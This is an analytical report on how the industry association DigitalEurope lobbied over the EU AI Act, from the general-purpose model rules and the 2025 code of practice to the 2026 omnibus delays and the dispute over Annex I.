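Some of DigitalEurope's evidence was also weaker than it looked. Its joint statement warned that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring a single AI-enabled product into compliance. The figure came from a study supporting the Commission's original impact assessment. In October, DigitalEurope had pointed out that this assessment did not analyse the rules for general-purpose AI, so the figure doesn't include the cost of those rules.

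The final Act is much better for industry than Parliament's text. It drops Parliament's requirements for developers of ordinary models to reduce risks to democracy or the environment, check their data for bias, run a quality management system and register in a database. Articles 53 and 55 do not require providers to cut energy use or involve independent experts. The difference is smaller for the most advanced models, because Article 55 keeps duties on testing, risk reduction and cybersecurity, and adds incident reporting, which Parliament's Article 28b did not require.

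Parliament's text is a better baseline than the 2021 proposal for judging the final negotiations, because the proposal came before these models were mass-market products and the Council had already moved away from it in 2022. But Parliament's position was an opening bid and was unlikely to survive intact. In November 2023 the realistic outcomes ranged from the self-regulation that the three governments wanted to something close to Article 28b. For ordinary models, the final rules are closer to what those governments and DigitalEurope wanted, except on copyright, while the rules for the top tier are closer to Parliament's position.

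DigitalEurope's members had different interests in these rules, which complicates the view that it is a vehicle for Big Tech. The think tank The Future Society estimated in 2023 that about ten providers would face the strictest rules, including DigitalEurope's members Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Most other members use AI models or build on them, and stand to gain from the duty on developers to share information. Yet DigitalEurope argued in its October paper that the companies deploying general-purpose systems were "best positioned" to meet the Act's full requirements. That position suits model developers better than their customers. It may reflect the larger companies' influence on the association's drafting, although smaller members may also have feared that strict rules would keep the best models out of Europe.

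### Start-ups, American companies and governments

The three governments had more power over the text than any lobby, because they vote in the Council. They had also taken their position before DigitalEurope welcomed it in a joint statement. The codes of practice in the presidency's draft resemble the governments' proposal for self-regulation, and DigitalEurope had not asked for such codes in its October paper.

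European start-ups gave these governments a reason to act. Mistral AI, central to France's plans for a national industry, raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding in May 2023. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company as a co-founder, argued publicly that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped start an open letter that 150 European companies signed. The German start-up Aleph Alpha had raised $500 million, and Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, linked Europe's competitiveness to developing AI at home. Corporate Europe Observatory noted that both start-ups had ties to American technology companies, but gave no evidence that those companies directed the start-ups' lobbying.

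DigitalEurope could have influenced the governments through its national members. The signatories of its statement included Numeum and AFNUM from France, Bitkom and ZVEI from Germany, and Anitec-Assinform from Italy. They may have lobbied their own ministries earlier in the autumn, but the statement came too late to explain the objection.

The American companies disagreed about a separate tier of rules for the most capable models. Microsoft accepted such rules in its October paper, while Google told governments to reject the tier, which was closer to DigitalEurope's view that the category could not be measured. The final Act follows neither company completely, but its heavier duties for the most capable models are closer to Microsoft's request. Microsoft also asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts from Article 28b, a request DigitalEurope did not make in its October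 paper. The final Articles 53 and 55 contain no such references. On copyright, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed disclosure, as DigitalEurope did, and all of them failed.

### The dispute over the code of practice

The Act left it to the code to specify what these duties mean in practice, and lobbying continued while it was being drafted. From September 2024, thirteen independent experts drafted the code in four working groups, with comments from about 1,000 participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that technology companies had used better access to weaken the text.

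The evidence on access comes largely from interviews with participants. Companies that develop models attended dedicated workshops with the chairs of the working groups, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. Other participants submitted questions through an online tool and could respond only with emojis during meetings. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. According to one participant, organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were possible.

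The two groups also compared company papers with successive drafts. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination be moved from the list of systemic risks that every signatory must address to an optional list, and the third draft moved it. On copyright, the same draft replaced a duty to check third-party datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them, and softened a ban on infringing uses in the same way.

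This is better evidence of influence than any available for DigitalEurope, because specific requests came before specific changes. It is not conclusive, since the experts may have had their own reasons for the changes. But ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that MEPs who had negotiated the Act, including Benifei, wrote to the Commission that the drafts were watering down the law. De La Feld's *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025) quoted them as saying that assessing several systemic risks had "suddenly become entirely voluntary".

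The Commission rejected the charge of unequal treatment. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops for developers. The workshops had a practical case, since developers would have to follow the code and the law did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Google also complained to the Commission, saying that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

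The campaigners' second concern was the consultancies that helped the Commission with the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won an award as a Microsoft partner. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. A public management professor they consulted said that such ties did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Later that June, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati, who worked at The Future Society, wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a few American companies had also had exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

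The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, after three drafts and a delay (Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*). The companies kept some, but not all, of what they had gained in the third draft. The final code did not put discrimination back on the list of risks that signatories must always treat as systemic, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must still consider whether other risks, including those to fundamental rights, are systemic in their case. The copyright chapter drops the provision on third-party datasets but requires signatories to prohibit infringing uses in their terms.

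Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI were among the companies that signed the code of practice. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission told Andrews that signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty (*European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). But Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* points out that signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

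DigitalEurope's part in the code is unclear. The 2025 investigation cites papers from Google, Microsoft, Meta and BusinessEurope but does not mention DigitalEurope. The three companies lobbied under their own names, so their success was not necessarily DigitalEurope's.

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market by then, providers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, up to a maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (RiskTemplate (2026)). By early December it had held that power for only four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will judge companies that rely on the code, or those like Meta that do not.

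## Deadlines, product law and rights assessments, 2023 to 2026

In its October 2023 paper, DigitalEurope also made three requests about how the high-risk rules would work in practice. It asked for at least 48 months before the Act applied, and for the bodies that already check product safety to handle AI in Annex I products. It also asked lawmakers to drop Parliament's plan for fundamental rights impact assessments by deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. In the 2024 Act, lawmakers mostly refused the first two requests and partly granted the third. DigitalEurope raised all three subjects again when the EU reopened the law, and had more success on deadlines than on anything else.

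### What the 2024 Act did

The Commission's 2021 proposal gave companies 24 months to prepare, and the Council wanted 36. DigitalEurope asked for 48 so that authorities, certifiers and technical standards would be ready. It pointed to the EU's medical device rules, where problems with product assessments had led the Commission to propose a delay of at least three and a half years.

The Act set staggered dates, counted from its entry into force on 1 August 2024. The bans applied after six months and the rules for general-purpose models after 12. The high-risk rules were due after 24 months for Annex III systems and 36 months for AI in Annex I products, so no group of companies got the 48 months.

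DigitalEurope wanted existing notified bodies, the organisations that governments authorise to certify products, to be recognised automatically. Article 43(3) lets a manufacturer follow the conformity procedure in the law that already covers its product, with the AI Act's requirements added to that check. But a notified body can check the AI requirements only if an authority has assessed it against some of the Act's criteria for notified bodies. The Commission's proposal already contained a version of this clause, and DigitalEurope had called it insufficient.

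The association came closer to its goal on rights assessments. It had argued that they duplicated the impact assessments required by data protection law and made little sense for industrial AI. Parliament's version covered deployers of nearly all Annex III systems. The final Article 27 covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A manufacturer that uses AI to hire staff is exempt, but DigitalEurope's banking members, such as Banco Santander and ING, must assess their credit-scoring systems. The Council's text had no such duty, so an ordinary compromise between Parliament and the Council would explain the result even if DigitalEurope had no influence.

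### The campaign to reopen the Act

By June 2025 the Commission was preparing to simplify its digital laws. DigitalEurope's *Digital simplification package* (2025) replaced the association's fixed 48 months with a proposal that each high-risk requirement apply only 12 months after publication of the relevant harmonised standard. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that companies can follow to gain a legal presumption that they comply.

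This request had no final date. DigitalEurope also wanted to abolish the Commission's power to write "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, because it thought they discouraged companies from investing in standards. Together, the two changes would have made the start of the high-risk rules depend on a process that industry helps to run, and removed the Commission's main alternative if that process was delayed.

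The Commission's omnibus proposal of November 2025 also linked the deadlines to standards. The rules would start once the Commission decided that enough support was available, and no later than December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026), published on 16 February, objected that this left the dates to the Commission's judgement. It asked for the two latest dates to become the default deadlines, in a separate law that Parliament and the Council could pass quickly. Otherwise, it warned, Parliament and the Council would accept a weak reform to get the delay through in time.

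DigitalEurope's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a letter of 12 March, repeated the request for a separate delay and called for a change to Annex I. Many of its 48 signatories were not independent of DigitalEurope, since at least 27 appear among the national associations on its 2023 membership list. The others included the carmakers' association ACEA, MedTech Europe and the Federation of German Industries. CCIA and DOT Europe, which had criticised the 2023 deal, did not sign. Manufacturers had the most to gain from the Annex I request, which suggests that DigitalEurope was not lobbying for Big Tech alone.

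### The merger and the "sector exit"

Annex I of the 2024 Act has two sections. Machinery was in Section A, so the manufacturer of a factory robot with an AI component that stops its arm when a worker comes too close would have had to meet both the AI Act and machinery law. Cars and aircraft are in Section B, where the AI Act's requirements apply to manufacturers only once the EU writes them into that sector's law. DigitalEurope wanted to move everything in Section A, including medical devices, radio equipment and toys, into Section B.

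Parliament adopted this merger as its position on 26 March 2026, two weeks after the joint letter and nine months after DigitalEurope's first detailed request. Opponents called it a "sector exit". DigitalEurope's *Q&A* (2026), published on 9 April, lists and answers their arguments. TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to the German certification industry, had found that 11 of the 12 laws in Section A contained no requirements specific to AI. The certifiers' association TIC Council warned of a regulatory gap of five to ten years. The German trade union confederation DGB feared that people working alongside machines would lose protection. An open letter against the merger was signed by 32 organisations, including BEUC and associations of doctors and hospitals.

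DigitalEurope replied that the 11 laws lacked AI requirements because nobody had added them yet. After the merger, the Commission would add them through delegated acts, which are quicker than new legislation because the Commission adopts them itself under powers in an existing law. Products would stay high-risk, and their makers would face the same obligations through a single procedure. The association also said Section A was not working. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to seek approval under the AI Act, and the two sets of rules used conflicting concepts. For example, the AI Act requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, while medical device law accepts some risks if the clinical benefit justifies them.

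The complaint about duplication is convincing, but the claim that only the procedure would change is less so. Section A obligations apply on a date fixed by law, while those in Section B apply only once the Commission acts. According to DigitalEurope, Parliament's text said sectoral rules must not go beyond the AI Act, so the Act would set a maximum for those rules, not a minimum. DigitalEurope also said it was not asking to eliminate any conformity assessment, yet it expected costs to "drop dramatically" because more manufacturers could assess their own products. That would change who checks the products. As DigitalEurope pointed out, the certifiers had an interest too, since compulsory outside assessments bring them work.

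### The €300,000 compliance bill

Throughout the campaign, DigitalEurope relied on its 2023 estimate that one AI-enabled product could cost a company with 50 employees well over €300,000. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”* repeated the figure and described it as data compiled by the Commission.

The figure comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which consultants wrote for the Commission. The joint letter of March 2026 gives it more exactly, as up to €319,000 in initial costs plus up to €150,000 a year for a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system. The 2023 statement left out "up to" and "high-risk". The study estimated that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, so the figure does not apply to most AI-enabled products.

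Much of the estimated cost for a small company comes from setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures that keep a product compliant. A company that already has one would pay much less. DigitalEurope's *Q&A* says makers of medical devices must already have such systems, so the estimate is a poor guide to costs in one of the industries DigitalEurope was defending.

The study's estimate for the whole economy uses different assumptions. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022), a consultancy paper on costs for smaller companies, explains that the study treated compliance costs as a fixed proportion of the total value of the AI market. The study also assumed that companies broke even, and it did not distinguish between those that provide AI and those that use it. All these calculations date from 2021, before lawmakers added the Article 6 filter and rewrote many of the duties.

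By 2026 the estimate had grown to between €320,000 and €600,000 for a company of about 50 people, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. The joint letter attributed the higher number to a 2025 study by the German AI Association, but the *Q&A*, four weeks later, said its figures were based on "Commission methodology", notably the 2021 study. The reference list in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* breaks the German figures down into €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. These add up to about €600,000, which suggests that DigitalEurope's "initial" cost includes annual spending.

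DigitalEurope also estimated the total cost at €31 billion over five years for 2.2 million manufacturers, or about €2,800 per company a year. If a company paid €600,000 upfront and €150,000 in each of the five years, €31 billion would cover about 23,000 companies, roughly 1 per cent of the manufacturers. The costs may be serious for those companies, but most manufacturers would pay little or nothing.

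### What the omnibus changed

Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but disagreement over Annex I delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached one on 7 May. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III would have started to apply.

The rules for uses such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, 40 months after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The rules for Annex I products apply from 2 August 2028, after 48 months. DigitalEurope had requested 48 months in 2023, so it got the full period for product AI and eight months less for the other uses. The bans and the rules for general-purpose models had already started to apply, so the 48 months never covered the whole Act.

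The delay also has a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. According to the regulation's recitals, a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

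| DigitalEurope's request, 2025–26 | Regulation 2026/1744 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 and August 2028 as default dates | Both dates fixed, with no link to standards | Met |
| A separate, faster law for the delay | One law for the delay and the other amendments | Refused |
| All Annex I products in Section B | Only machinery moves | Partly met |
| Data protection assessments instead of rights assessments | Rights assessments stay; deployers can reuse data protection work | Fallback met |
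| No compulsory template for monitoring systems after sale | Guidance with a voluntary template | Met |
| 12 months' grace on transparency, for providers and deployers | Four months, only for providers that must mark AI-generated content | Mostly refused |
| No common specifications | Commission keeps the power to adopt them | Refused |
| An AI Office independent of the Commission | No such change; the office gains powers to inspect and fine | Refused |

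Machinery law was one of the 12 laws in Section A, and the other 11 stay there. The regulation also addresses the gap that critics of the merger had feared, by requiring the Commission to add AI requirements to machinery law. These must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. The robot manufacturer gets a single set of rules, but no more time than the general delay allows.

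Medical devices stay in Section A. In December 2025 the Commission had used a separate health bill to propose moving them to Section B, a proposal DigitalEurope called the result of "sustained industry advocacy". The omnibus did not include that change.

Manufacturers in the remaining sectors got other concessions. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it can limit the AI Act's requirements because product law already gives equivalent protection. Notified bodies approved under product law can check AI systems under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This permission is a temporary version of the recognition DigitalEurope sought in 2023.

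The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience or to improve performance does not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In 2023, DigitalEurope had asked for the category to cover only AI that directly affects safety or materially influences decisions about it.

DigitalEurope lost its main request on rights assessments for a second time. Article 27 remains, but deployers can now copy or refer to relevant parts of their data protection assessments. In its 2023 paper, the association had asked for at least this kind of combination if the duty stayed. Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

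### Why the deadlines moved

Late standards are the simplest explanation for the delay. The European Commission cited missing standards and slow appointment of national authorities when it proposed the omnibus. DigitalEurope reported in June 2025 that standards due that August might not all be ready before December 2026. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counted about 35 planned standards, each of which could take a company 6 to 12 months to implement, and called for at least another year. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* reported that only eight member states had clearly designated their market surveillance authorities. The Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argued that large model developers could cope with the original dates much more easily.

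The EU would probably have postponed the rules even without DigitalEurope's lobbying, because so much of the system was unfinished. The association's 2023 warning about standards proved correct, but that weakens the case that lobbying caused the delay, because officials could see the problem for themselves. They did have an alternative in common specifications, which DigitalEurope opposed throughout.

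The narrower definition of a safety component and the transfer of machinery had more to do with the Commission's competitiveness agenda than with missing standards. The Commission had promised to cut regulatory burdens, and DigitalEurope wrote its June 2025 paper for a simplification package that was already being prepared. National governments also had their own industries to protect. According to DigitalEurope, Germany wanted sectoral rules to take precedence where they overlapped with the AI Act, and economy ministries in six other countries, including France and Italy, were open to the merger or to similar changes.

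The United States was also pressing for lighter rules. In a speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned Europe against excessive regulation. This pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act, but it does not explain why machinery moved and medical devices did not.

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's omnibus proposals with industry's demands, article by article, and argued that Big Tech had shaped them. DigitalEurope published a rebuttal in February, in which it denied, among other things, being a Big Tech lobby. Its own papers give some support to the campaigners' broader point about industry. In June 2025 it had asked the Commission to link the deadlines to standards, stop requiring registration of systems that use the filter, and drop the compulsory monitoring template. All three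 ideas appeared in some form in the November proposal. Because the requests came first, the case for influence is stronger than in 2023, when the main compromise on the filter came before DigitalEurope's paper. But other lobbies were making similar requests, and Parliament and the Council later rejected the change on registration and replaced the link to standards with fixed dates.

Parliament's support for the merger is the other notable success. It adopted almost exactly what DigitalEurope had requested, though carmakers, medical technology companies and machine builders had also campaigned for it. The final deal moved only one sector. The approaching August deadline may have weakened Parliament's negotiating position, since holding out for the full merger risked losing the delay. DigitalEurope had warned of this in February, and the March letter said the rushed talks could become a "missed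 opportunity".

The legal scholar Raposo (2026) reached a similar verdict after the law passed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only bought itself more time. Raposo shares industry's view that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, so her disappointment doesn't show that lobbying changed nothing. Her description fits Annex III well, because the duties on hiring and credit systems were delayed but are otherwise largely the same. It fits machinery less well. For the other Annex I products, much depends on which requirements the Commission decides to limit in August 2027.
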